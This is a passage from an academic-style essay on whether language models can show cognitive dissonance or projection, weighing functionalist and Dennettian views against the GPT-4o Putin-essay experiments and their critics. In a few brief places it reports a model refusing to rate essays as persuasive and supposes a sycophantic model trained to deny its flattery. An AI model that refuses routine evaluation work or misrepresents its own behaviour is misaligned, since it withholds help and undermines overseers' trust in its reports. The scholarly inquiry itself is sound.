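In the 1970s, the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out a weakness in the comparison with heat. A stove would still be hot if nobody could feel it, because the feeling is only our way of detecting heat, but a pain that nobody feels does not seem to be a pain. If discomfort is like pain, it cannot exist without being felt.

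David Lewis's version of functionalism, which *AI Wellbeing* describes, makes it easier to see what the disagreement is about. Lewis takes the accepted statements about a mental state, replaces its name with a variable, and looks for something that makes the statements true. Applied to Festinger's theory, this gives:

There is a state *x* such that a conflict between cognitions causes *x*, *x* causes a change in one of the cognitions, and that change reduces *x*.

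Whatever fits the description is dissonance. The description uses *x* in place of the word "discomfort". Someone who thinks the feeling is essential will add "and *x* is uncomfortable". The first premise then fails for dissonance if "uncomfortable" has its ordinary meaning, but survives if it means only that the system tends to get rid of *x*.

Functionalists also disagree about where the accepted statements should come from. Lewis took them from common sense. *AI Wellbeing* contrasts his approach with psychofunctionalism, which takes a state's role from scientific psychology. There is little common-sense theory of dissonance, so its role has to come from psychologists, and their account may include details of human biology that no chatbot shares.

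Even in people, the feeling Festinger described might not play the role he gave it. The 2024 replication could not show whether the students' discomfort affected their attitudes. If it did not, then on Lewis's approach, whatever did change their attitudes might be a better candidate for *x*, even if it involved no feeling.

The first premise is more plausible for denial, because Freud's patients were supposedly unaware of what they denied. Denial can be described without mentioning any feeling, as information about a trait that affects how people judge others but not how they describe themselves. But that description would also fit someone who had never been asked about the trait. Freud's explanation was that acknowledging the trait would be distressing, which brings a feeling back into the definition.

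A functionalist can again treat distress as whatever the system tends to avoid. Social projection doesn't need to be reinterpreted this way, because using one's own choice as a guide to other people's is already a causal process. The first premise is therefore hardly controversial for social projection.

### Whether a learned system could have such a process

A common objection to the second premise is that a language model only predicts the next token. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that this description and a psychological one can both be true. We can explain a person's action by their neurons or by their reasons, and few people think that the first explanation makes the second false. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-token prediction and a logic problem. The training objective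 does not determine what process a model learns for solving it.

This reply shows only that a model could have learned a process like dissonance, not that any model has. Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss the "robustness strategy", which casts doubt on an ability by showing that it disappears when the task changes slightly. A pupil who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but guesses on everyone else's has probably not learned arithmetic. Similarly, if a model's ratings shift after an essay on Putin but not after an otherwise similar essay, there is reason to suspect that it hasn't learned a process like dissonance.

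They warn against concluding from a single failure that a system lacks an ability, since something else may have kept the ability from showing. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. Similarly, a model might have a process like dissonance but show no shift in its ratings because its developers trained it to give balanced answers about politicians.

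Dissonance requires a conflict, so the model needs a view for its essay to conflict with. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards) would encode dispositional attitudes, and the activations would encode occurrent ones.

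A model's usual opinion of Putin could therefore be in its weights, while the essay affects its activations through the context window. The two can conflict. But the conversation doesn't change the weights, so the model will give its usual opinion again in a new conversation. In people, dissonance is supposed to change the attitude itself.

A defender of the second premise can answer that the attitudes belong to the model in a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder let models reason about a case, started several continuations from the same point, and measured the degree of belief in each. They found that beliefs changed considerably as a model reasoned, so it is sometimes useful to credit a single run with its own beliefs. On this view, dissonance in a chatbot could be real but would last no longer than the conversation.

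Social projection only requires that the model's own answer influence its estimate of other people's answers. Defensive projection requires much more. Developers might train a model that flatters users to say it never does, and the model might then find flattery in other chatbots' replies. It would have the trait, deny it and attribute it to others, but this might not be defensive projection, because the denial may come directly from the training examples and the attribution from having seen a lot of flattery.

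To match Freud's account of projection, the model would have to deny a trait because it was unwelcome, and finding that trait in others would have to bring some relief. Nothing about neural networks rules this out in principle. But the process is more elaborate than dissonance, and psychologists are not sure it occurs in people.

### Belief as a tool for prediction

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to use mental terms without first finding out what is inside a system. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three strategies for predicting behaviour. From the *physical stance* we use the laws of physics, and from the *design stance* we assume that an object will do what its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it shows. From the *intentional stance* we treat the object as a rational agent:

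1. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation.
2. Work out what it ought to want.
3. Predict that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the full sense of the word. He anticipates the objection that anything would then qualify. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. But we already knew it would stay, so the beliefs and desires add nothing to the prediction.

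In other cases psychological terms add a great deal. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour by calculating the movement of every particle. A woman answers the telephone and asks her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner, to buy some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian must calculate every turn and near-collision on the way to make the same prediction.

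The Martian also misses that the prediction would still have been correct if the husband had taken another road or bought a different wine. Dennett concludes that this pattern is real and that only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can see it.

This is the main reply to people who would describe chatbots only in mechanical terms, and Chalmers makes a similar one. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict an AI system's behaviour better, but says that people may be unable to follow it, that it leaves out why the system acted, and that it may miss generalisations. Grzankowski and colleagues add that "it predicts the next token" is compatible with any output, so it can explain any output afterwards but can't be used to predict which one the system will produce.

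Smolin and Wilder's work shows how to test whether a mental term is useful in this way. They tried to predict models' answers from a single degree of belief, using 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second number did not noticeably improve the predictions, and weaker models were much less predictable.

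"Belief" in this sense is close to what MacCorquodale and Meehl called an intervening variable, since it makes no claim about the model's internal workings. A comparable test of dissonance would estimate its strength from a few measures, such as the change in a rating, and use that estimate to predict others, such as whether the model plays down the topic's importance.

However, Dennett's approach gives less support for attributing dissonance than for attributing belief. The intentional stance starts by assuming that an agent has no contradictory beliefs. Dennett writes that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, the strategy does not clearly establish what they believe, and there may be no fact of the matter. The stance is therefore least reliable for dissonance, which begins with contradiction, and for defensive projection, which involves self-deception.

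Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by introducing terms that do not require one. A thermostat may not believe anything, but it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes. In a later talk and paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. He leaves open whether any quasi-beliefs are also real beliefs.

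One could define "quasi-dissonance" in the same way. But self-perception can also explain people's behaviour in dissonance experiments, so a chatbot that imitated that behaviour perfectly would have both quasi-dissonance and quasi-self-perception. The prefix removes the claim about minds but does not help researchers choose between two explanations of the same ratings.

Another worry is that the standard is too low. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. One possible answer, suggested by Dennett's lectern, is that anyone who knew ELIZA's short list of rules could predict its replies without mentioning desires.

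Changing the vocabulary may not end the argument. In the satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker offers to replace "beliefs" with "probability distribution", then "belief-like representation", then "risk representations". The audience objects to each, rejecting the last on the grounds that models cannot feel risk.

### Names that promise too much

In 1976 the American computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues for the opposite habit. His paper *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* made fun of "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program "understand". In an article with the same title, Ireson-Paine explains that these names describe what programmers would like a program to do, not what it does. McDermott suggested giving the procedure a meaningless name like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced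 that it understood something.

The simulations of dissonance are a good place to try this. If the Festinger actor's program recorded "G0034" instead of discomfort, we would see an entry that follows a contradiction and leads to a search for ways to resolve it. It would still have part of the role Festinger described, but nobody would be tempted to think that it hurt. (With a language model the renaming has to be done carefully, because the word "discomfort" in its instructions may itself affect what it writes.)

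McDermott addressed his warning to programmers, who name the parts they write. Nobody names the parts of a learned network in advance, but researchers can make the same mistake later by labelling a pattern of activations "conflict" because it appears when the network processes a few stories about conflict.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, observes in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. He argues that we ordinarily use "believes" for agents that interact with the world and can check their beliefs against it. He thinks the word becomes more suitable as a model gains tools, cameras or a robot body.

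Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds later suggested thinking of chatbots as playing roles. This lets us say that the *character* believes or wants something without saying that the model does. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. An honest player thinks of an object at the start. A chatbot may say it has thought of one without having chosen anything, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

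The example matters for dissonance because the model may likewise have no settled opinion of Putin that the essay could contradict. It may just continue the conversation as someone who had written that essay would. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) goes further and treats what we say about chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

Behaviour that comes from role-play can still be harmful and predictable. If a chatbot plays a person who becomes committed to whatever they have just argued, users will encounter that commitment whatever produces it. But the role-play explanation does change what the word "dissonance" refers to, and critics of the GPT-4o study accuse it of confusing different levels of explanation.

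### Sorting the analogy

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse divided the properties involved in comparisons like these into three groups. Physicists once explained the behaviour of gases by comparing their molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse called such shared properties the *positive analogy*. Colour belongs to the *negative analogy*, because billiard balls have it and molecules do not. The remaining properties, which may or may not be shared, form the *neutral analogy*. Hesse thought these made a model valuable because they suggest what to investigate next.

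The same method works for dissonance and projection. It helps to try it first on three cases we understand better than we understand language models.

Suppose a room is at 60 degrees and its thermostat is set to 70. The mismatch closes a switch that turns on the boiler, and the switch opens again once the room is warm. This is similar to Festinger's comparison of dissonance with hunger, in which a mismatch produces a state that leads to its own removal. A definition of dissonance that mentioned only these features would apply to thermostats.

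A thermostat differs from a person with cognitive dissonance in two ways. A temperature and a setting do not contradict each other the way "the task was boring" and "I said it was fun" do, and the thermostat changes the room, while people with dissonance usually change their minds. A thermostat would come closer if it responded to a broken boiler by lowering its setting to 60. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives another reason to distinguish thermostats from minds. An animal looks for food in many ways that share no single chemical explanation, so saying that it wants food tells us something new, whereas one simple mechanism already explains everything a thermostat does.

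A thermostat's error can also resemble social projection. If the sensor is too close to the device's own warm electronics, the thermostat will overestimate the room's temperature. It registers its own warmth as the room's, but it has no representation of itself that could omit that warmth, and the error doesn't protect it from anything.

Unlike the thermostat, Shultz and Lepper's consonance network has cognitions that conflict, and it resolves the conflict by changing an attitude. But it has no counterpart to the thermostat's switch, because no separate state comes between the conflict and the change. Each unit responds directly to the units linked to it, and consonance is only an intervening variable in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense. The network therefore fits Lewis's description of dissonance only if the conflict itself counts as *x*.

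A modeller could build something like projection into such a network by linking "I am dishonest" to "other people are dishonest". If a firmly held "I am a good person" weakened the first belief while the second stayed strong, the result would look like denial and attribution, even though the network would feel no distress about dishonesty.

Suppose an actor plays a student who was paid a dollar to praise a dull task. She hesitates, looks unhappy and appears to persuade herself that the pegs were interesting. Her behaviour matches a real student's more closely than the other two systems' behaviour does, and if someone asks her in character, she will say that she feels terrible. Yet she may have no opinion of the pegs. She behaves this way because she knows the script and how people act.

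| Feature of dissonance | Thermostat | Consonance network | Actor herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves like a person in conflict | Absent | Shared, in its ratings | Shared |
| Its own cognitions conflict | Absent | Shared | Absent |
| The conflict produces a separate state | Shared, for a mismatch | Absent | Absent |
| An attitude of its own changes | Absent | Shared | Unknown |
| Discomfort | Absent | Absent | Unknown |

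The last two entries are unknown because some actors work themselves into the feelings they portray, and arguing for a position on stage may make it more convincing to them. Actor and character can also differ in projection. A generous actor who plays a miser complaining about his stingy neighbours displays denial and attribution, but he has no stinginess of his own to project.

An actor playing a conflicted character has to keep track of the character's conflict to perform well, which affects what she does next. An experimenter who could look inside her head might find a representation of conflict that controls her behaviour, but this would not show that she is in conflict herself. Normally we could find out by talking to her after the play, but a chatbot's ordinary assistant persona is already a character, so it is not clear what would count as talking to the chatbot out of character.

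Someone could reply that this makes the comparison with an actor misleading. If the performance never ends and the tracked conflict has all the effects of a real one, perhaps it is real and belongs to the character. Chalmers is sympathetic to a view like this, since he thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation. Shanahan would be more inclined to keep the psychological term in quotation marks.

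Some features of dissonance, such as a rise in skin conductance and a response to sedatives, clearly belong to the negative analogy for language models, because a chatbot has no skin or bloodstream. Most other features are neutral until someone tests them, including a state that depends on a conflict between the model's own attitudes.

### The evidence each reading would need

If the terms describe only behaviour, researchers need to find a pattern that resembles the human one on more than one measure. For dissonance, the attitude change should persist when the wording and topic change, and measures of dissonance taken from some answers should predict other answers. Researchers also need to distinguish this change from simpler patterns, such as agreeing with whatever text came last. For projection, a model's own answer would have to influence its estimates of other people more than the same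 information from another source does.

The functional reading requires evidence from inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and dispositions to act before they attribute beliefs and desires. For dissonance, researchers would have to find a pattern of activations that appears when the model's essay contradicts its own view but not when the model reads about someone else's dilemma. The pattern should fade once the model has changed its rating.

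Researchers would then have to steer the pattern. Weakening it should reduce the change in the model's rating, as a sedative reduced the change in students' attitudes in 1978, even though the essay is still in the context window. If the rating changes just as much, the pattern does not have the role that Festinger gave to discomfort. To demonstrate defensive projection, a similar experiment on denial would have to show that making a trait less unwelcome to the model leads it both to admit the trait and to see less of it in others.

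Results of this kind would not be conclusive on their own. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that classifying an internal state as a belief, desire or intention by its function is a powerful method, but that ecological worries count against the tools researchers use to apply it, even in standard cases. A state that has the right effects in an artificial test may have different effects in ordinary conversations.

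The most obvious evidence for the experiential reading would be a model's report that it feels uncomfortable. Grzankowski and colleagues generally defend psychological descriptions of language models, but they make an exception for such reports. Models learn from many human descriptions of feelings, which is probably enough to explain why they produce such descriptions themselves. This explanation is an alternative to the idea that models feel something, whereas the explanation that a model "predicts the next token" is compatible with the idea that it reasons.

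Evidence about a model's internal states would not settle whether it feels discomfort either. Chalmers thinks that inferring consciousness from physical or computational facts may require a scientific theory of how those facts give rise to it, and researchers have not agreed on one. The same recording of the model's activations could be consistent with a theory that requires a living body, which would rule out discomfort in a chatbot, and with one that requires only the right kind of information processing, which might allow it.

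## The GPT-4o essay experiments and the dispute over them

Lehr and colleagues recorded only what GPT-4o wrote, so their experiments directly test whether it shows dissonance as a pattern of behaviour. Any claim about a process inside the model is an inference from the ratings it gave, and the dispute is largely about that inference.

In January 2025, Lehr and colleagues posted a preprint whose title attributed "humanlike patterns of cognitive consistency" to GPT-4o. When the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the article in May, the title used "cognitive dissonance" instead, although the abstract still used "cognitive consistency effects". Consistency is the broader term. In the preprint, Lehr and colleagues count self-perception theory, which involves no discomfort, among the theories of consistency. The published title names one theory, but the experiments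 were not designed to distinguish it from the others.

### The two studies

In Study 1, the researchers held 150 conversations with GPT-4o in October 2024. They asked for a positive essay on Putin in 50, a negative one in 50, and an essay on the normal distribution in the other 50. Every request offered a free choice, but those about Putin hinted at which type to write. Experimenters use the same technique with human volunteers, who usually write the essay the experiment needs and still feel that they chose freely.

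GPT-4o then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers told it once, before the ratings, to disregard the essay, but told it in every question to rely on its general knowledge.

GPT-4o judged Putin more harshly on some days and in some ChatGPT accounts than in others, so the researchers always ran one conversation of each type in the same account on the same day. The model also sometimes described Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which would be 2.5 on the scale, and then gave him 3.5. The researchers had not planned for this mismatch. They scored the words and the numbers separately and used the average of the two in their main analysis.

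The researchers combined the four ratings into one score, scaled so that the average over all conversations is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. The average score was 1.04 after positive essays, 0.00 after essays on statistics and −1.03 after negative essays.

Lehr and colleagues accepted that this could be a context window effect, but reasoned that such an effect would be the same whether or not the model had been free to choose. In their preregistered Study 2, they held 900 conversations and gave the model no choice in half of them. In that half, they told the model that it must write a particular essay and ended the request with a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

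| Essay | Average score, ordered to write it | Average score, free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

To find how far an essay moved the ratings, we subtract the score after the essay on statistics in the same column:

- Positive essay, ordered: 0.846 − (−0.100) = 0.946
- Positive essay, free to choose: 1.241 − 0.005 = 1.236
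- Negative essay, ordered: −0.913 − (−0.100) = −0.813
- Negative essay, free to choose: −1.081 − 0.005 = −1.086

Having a choice therefore added 0.29 units to the effect of a positive essay and 0.27 to the effect of a negative one. Chance would not easily explain either difference. Comparing the two columns directly makes the effect of choice look larger for positive essays (0.40) than for negative ones (0.17), because the wording that offered a choice went with slightly higher ratings of Putin whatever the essay was about.

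Lehr and colleagues write that choice "sharply amplified" the shift, which was about a third larger when GPT-4o had a choice than when it did not. They acknowledge that context window effects may account for the shift that occurred without a choice, so their case for something like dissonance depends on that increase.

### What the effect sizes measure

Steven Lehr, one of the lead authors, called the effects statistically "enormous" in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a news article about the study. The researchers measured them with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups:

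d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

When GPT-4o had a free choice, its scores after writing positive and negative essays differed by a d of 4.18. In the 2024 replication with students, writing an essay in favor of higher fees rather than a neutral essay had an effect of 0.31.

These numbers are hard to compare because they are divided by different kinds of standard deviation. In a human experiment, the standard deviation comes largely from differences between people. GPT-4o's conversations all come from one model, so their standard deviation comes from random token selection and drift between days and accounts. It can be very small, which makes the resulting number large.

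Two pilot studies in the preprint's supplement show that d depends on how much ratings vary, as well as on the difference between average ratings. In one, GPT-4o rated Chinese president Xi Jinping's leadership an average of 5.45 on a 7-point scale after a positive essay it had been ordered to write, and 5.13 after an essay on statistics. That difference of about a third of a point gives a d of 0.86, whereas half a point on a 9-point scale gave 0.31 among the students, because their ratings varied more. In the other pilot, GPT-4o rated Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi exactly 5 every time it had freely written a positive essay and exactly 4 every time it had freely written about statistics. The standard deviation was zero, so d can't be calculated.

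On the original scale, according to Harvard, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after freely writing a positive essay than after freely writing a negative one, and his effect on Russia 2 points higher. These differences are large but mostly due to the essays. If choice accounted for the same share of them as it did for the combined score, it raised or lowered each rating by only about a fifth of a point.

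Study 2 also tested only one way of offering GPT-4o a choice and one way of withholding it. Its 150 conversations per condition give a precise estimate of how the model responds to those particular requests, but not of how it would respond if the same choice were offered in different words.

### From choice to selfhood

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has developed a functional analogue of the human sense of self. Their reasoning runs as follows:

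1. People change their attitudes more, or only, when they believe they chose to act as they did.
2. The main theories, including Aronson's and Bem's, all explain this by referring to a self.
3. If an effect depends on an agent's choice, there must be such an agent, at least as a point of reference.
4. GPT-4o's ratings depend on choice, so something in it must play the part of that agent.

The researchers also attribute to the model the beginnings of a drive towards consistency, but deny that the results indicate consciousness or free will. They think the model most likely mimics human characteristics, and say that nobody yet knows how closely its behaviour reflects the mechanisms in people. On the readings set out earlier, their claim is functional, not experiential. The lead authors were less guarded in conversation. Mahzarin Banaji, a Harvard psychologist, said that the shift was larger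 when GPT "believed that it had written the essay by freely choosing it".

The third step is the weakest. Shultz and Lepper's consonance network has nothing that works as a self, yet it also changes its attitude more when choice is high, only because the modellers made one link stronger.

Human observers are a closer comparison. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris had American students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real opinion. Some students learned that the writer had chosen the side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. The students attributed the essay's opinion to the writer in both cases, but more strongly when the writer had chosen. GPT-4o's ratings follow the same pattern. They shifted when it had no choice and shifted more when it did. The observers had not written anything, so their own selves were not involved.

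Jones and Harris's students judged the opinions of an essay's author, while GPT-4o gave an opinion of Putin. But the tasks are much the same if GPT-4o answers as a character whose opinions it has to infer from the conversation so far. It would then estimate how favourable the assistant is likely to be towards Putin, given that the assistant wrote a favourable essay and whether anyone insisted on it.

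Keeping track of what "the assistant" chose may be what Lehr and colleagues mean by a point of reference. If so, their conclusion may be true, but it is much weaker than the word "selfhood" suggests, because one can keep track of choices that aren't one's own, as a novelist does for every character.

### The critique and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey object to both words in the term "cognitive dissonance" in their August 2025 PNAS letter, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*.

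Their objection to "cognitive" is that Lehr and colleagues treated the context window as a rival hypothesis. It is simply a fact about language models that their output depends on the text in the window. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) has a useful notation for this. If x is a question, y an answer and c the text that has built up beforehand, the model's stated belief has shifted when the probability of its answer changes from

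p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c)

where ∅ means that there is no earlier text. The earlier text may be an attempt to persuade the model or just something it has read in the course of a task.

In the Putin experiment, c includes the essay, the request for it, and the instruction to disregard it. Lehr and colleagues had in mind a narrower effect, in which only the essay's tone carries over. That effect should indeed be the same with and without a choice. But the offer of a choice and the words "I insist" are also part of the context, and nothing about a context window would stop them from affecting the model's output. The instruction to disregard the essay doesn't remove it from the context and only adds another sentence that can affect the output.

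The critics are right about the context window, but their point does not favour their side, because if every effect in a language model works through the context window, a functional version of dissonance would too. Both the context window and next-token prediction are compatible with any output, so neither explains why offering a choice led to more extreme ratings.

The objection to the word "dissonant" is about authorship. According to Cummins and colleagues, the dissonance interpretation requires the model to distinguish text it wrote from text the user supplied. They repeated Study 1 three times with the original prompts. In each repetition, either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the researchers included a finished essay in the user's message. They used the ChatGPT website the first time and OpenAI's interface for programmers the second. The third time, they gave the model the whole exchange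 as a single text, with each part labeled as the user's or the model's.

The ratings moved towards the essay's position in every condition, even when the user had supplied the whole essay. Cummins and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was responding to its context in general and had no conflict to resolve.

The critics' experiments show that a shift can occur without authorship, but not that authorship makes no difference. People can be persuaded by essays they read as well as essays they write, so dissonance researchers look for an additional change in those who wrote. The relevant result is therefore the difference in size between the shift after writing and the shift after reading. The critics also argue that all text enters the context window regardless of who wrote it, but a model could still learn to use the markers between turns to respond differently to its own text. Other researchers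 have tested whether this happens.

The critics' strongest evidence challenges a claim that Lehr and colleagues had already qualified. They acknowledged in their original article that the Study 1 results alone could reflect context window effects. They based their conclusion on Study 2, in which the results differed depending on whether GPT-4o was given a choice. The critics did not vary choice, so their experiments do not explain that difference.

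*Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) begins by restating both findings, the shift after writing and the larger shift after choosing. Lehr and colleagues reject the accusation that they treated the model as a person, because they had written that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and that the results do not indicate sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. The reply's full title nevertheless describes the dissonance as "alarmingly humanlike".

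An experiment that varied both authorship and choice would distinguish between the positions better than either study does alone. In some trials, the user would supply an essay and say either that the model was free to refuse it or that the model had to accept it. If the wording about choice has an effect only when the model wrote the essay, general sensitivity to context is a poor explanation. If the wording has the same effect when someone else wrote it, there is little reason to think that the model is reconciling its opinion with its own behaviour.

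### What the offer of a choice might have changed

The critics have one argument that applies to Study 2. Small changes in a prompt, even in its formatting, can greatly alter a model's answers, and they see no evidence that the effect of choice is anything more than this sensitivity. The two requests did differ in more than whether they offered a choice. The one that did mentioned both good and bad leadership and a shortage of one kind of essay, while the other used emphatic wording to require a single position.

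The supplement to the original study contains an example of such sensitivity. In the third pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership style 2.94 when the researchers had required an essay about the normal distribution, but 2.52 when they had offered it a choice. The model had written nothing about Putin in either case. Lehr and colleagues suspect that the difference came from ChatGPT's memory feature, which saved a note in every conversation where the model had a choice and in none where it did not. They turned the feature off for the main studies, where the corresponding difference was small enough to be due to chance.

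Matyas and colleagues met a similar problem when they simulated the experiment in which people expect to eat a worm. Their characters originally started the day in a library, which the researchers had considered neutral. Many of the characters then behaved like academics and criticised the ethics of the experiment. The problem went away when each character could start the day somewhere that suited them.

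However, arbitrary sensitivity to wording would not favor any particular direction. In Study 2, choice raised ratings further after positive essays and lowered them further after negative ones, as dissonance theory predicts. If the wording were equally likely to strengthen or weaken the effect of each kind of essay, it would strengthen both only one time in four. The result could still be chance, but the critics need to account for it.

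The pilots make the pattern look less regular. Lehr and colleagues ran 12 and report that most supported the effect of choice. The first six varied considerably:

| Pilot | What GPT-4o rated | Stronger effect of positive essays with choice? | Stronger effect of negative essays with choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Putin's overall leadership | No | Yes |
| 2 | Putin's vision | No clear difference | Yes |
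| 3 | Putin's leadership style | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 4 | Xi's overall leadership | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 5 | Xi's overall leadership, with a reminder | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | El-Sisi's overall leadership, with a reminder | Yes | No |

The reminder was an extra question between the essay and the rating, such as whether GPT-4o agreed that it had just freely chosen to write a highly positive essay about Xi. The researchers added it after the third and fourth pilots because they worried that the effect might have been spurious, or that OpenAI had changed the model. The reminder makes the choice more prominent, but it also repeats what kind of essay the model has written. Study 2 did not use the reminder.

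The pilots give mixed support for Harvard's report that replications with Xi and El-Sisi confirmed the result. The effect was unclear for Xi until the researchers added the reminder, and with the reminder it appeared for only one kind of essay about El-Sisi. Some variation is unsurprising because the pilots were smaller than the main study, with 50 conversations per condition in the first three and at most 20 in the next three.

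GPT-4o may simply have written more convincingly when it was free to choose. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays on how clear they were, how positively they portrayed Putin, how good a leader the writer seemed to think he was, and how satisfying the argument would be to someone who agreed with it. They had planned to ask how persuasive the essays were, but Claude consistently refused to call positive essays about Putin persuasive.

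The essays differed only slightly between the two conditions. Accounting for Claude's ratings reduced the total effect of choice only from 0.56 to 0.53 units. Claude also judged the freely written negative essays to be slightly less negative than the other negative essays. If tone alone carried over, they should have led to milder ratings of Putin, but the ratings were harsher. Claude's scores clustered at the ends of the scale, with nearly every essay close to 7 out of 7 for clarity, so some differences may not have shown up. Still, this is reasonable evidence that the essays do not explain the effect of choice.

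Models' tendency to agree with their users does not obviously explain the effect either. A user who insists on a positive essay seems at least as favorable to Putin as one who says more positive essays are needed but leaves the choice to the model. If the model were agreeing with the user, its view of Putin should have shifted at least as much when it had no choice.

The results fit better with the account in which GPT-4o infers the writer's attitude from the essay, as Jones and Harris's observers did. This account predicts a shift without choice and a larger one with choice, in both directions, and it requires neither better essays nor discomfort. It fits less easily with the critics' finding that essays supplied by the user also moved the ratings. The tone of the text or a tendency to agree may be enough to explain that finding. More than one process could be involved, and Lehr and colleagues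 suggest a second pathway to explain the shift without choice.

Dissonance could explain both results only if GPT-4o held an opinion that both kinds of essay contradicted, and such an opinion is hard to identify. In the first pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 3.98 on average after writing an essay on statistics, on a scale where 4 means neither good nor bad. If that was its opinion, neither kind of essay contradicted it much. If the model privately had a low opinion of Putin and had only learned to sound balanced, a negative essay would have agreed with that opinion and produced little or no dissonance. Yet in Study 2 the negative essays moved the ratings almost as far as the positive ones, and giving the model a choice strengthened both effects by about the same amount.

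If neither position was far from the model's own, these results would count as self-perception rather than dissonance under Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's division. That fits the preprint's title but is harder to reconcile with the title of the journal version.

These results may not apply to later models. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* reports that GPT-4o judged a suspect more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2, a later model. If newer models are generally less affected by where information appears in a conversation, an essay might also have less influence on their ratings.

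### Recall of published experiments

GPT-4o may also have learned the result from psychologists. Its training text almost certainly included descriptions of induced-compliance experiments, many of them reporting that people change their attitudes more when they feel free to refuse. Lehr and colleagues used wording typical of that research. Lehr told Harvard that "Nothing in the literature says this should be happening", because dissonance is not known to be embedded in language the way prejudice against groups is. But the literature has described the effect in people for decades, and a model trained to predict text could reproduce it for that reason.

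*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested how much this kind of knowledge matters in other classic experiments. Each experiment had one version whose prompt named the effect under study and another that presented the same task as routine work. Each also had a version with the textbook material and one with invented content the model was unlikely to have seen. A model that shows the effect only when the prompt names it may be acting it out, and one that shows it only with the textbook material may be remembering it.

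One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which several people working for the experimenter gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of the real participants' answers matched the group's. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model went along 83% of the time on the textbook version and 39% on the invented one. In some of these responses, it gave the correct length and then wrote that it was following the group. Two of Meta's Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

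Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently when Bose both named the experiment and told it to be warm, cooperative and concerned with group harmony. It then conformed on 46% of the textbook trials but only 4% of the invented ones. Bose would expect this pattern if the model was recalling the particular experiment.

Gpt-oss-120B also showed the framing effect only with the name. People tend to prefer a certain outcome to a gamble when the options are described as lives saved, but prefer the gamble when the same options are described as deaths. Without the name, the model nearly always chose the certain outcome under both descriptions. With the name, it chose the certain outcome 99% of the time for gains and 38% for losses. The effect was even larger with invented scenarios, which rules out simple recall of the published figures, although the model could still have learned the expected result of such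 experiments.

Other effects did not depend on whether they were named. Anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary number on an estimate, appeared only for invented quantities for which the model had no other information, and naming it made little difference. The sunk cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, essentially never appeared.

Bose ran seven experiments, none of which tested dissonance. The sunk-cost experiment probably comes closest, since some psychologists explain that effect by people's need to justify their earlier decisions. The results therefore show that a model can produce a textbook effect when asked to, but not that GPT-4o did so in the Putin experiment.

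Lehr and colleagues never mentioned dissonance to the model, so their conversations are like the versions in which Bose left out the name. Conformity and framing effects were nearly absent in those versions. This is some evidence that recall does not explain the Putin results, but Bose used different models and did not test whether a model can recognise an experiment from its procedure alone.

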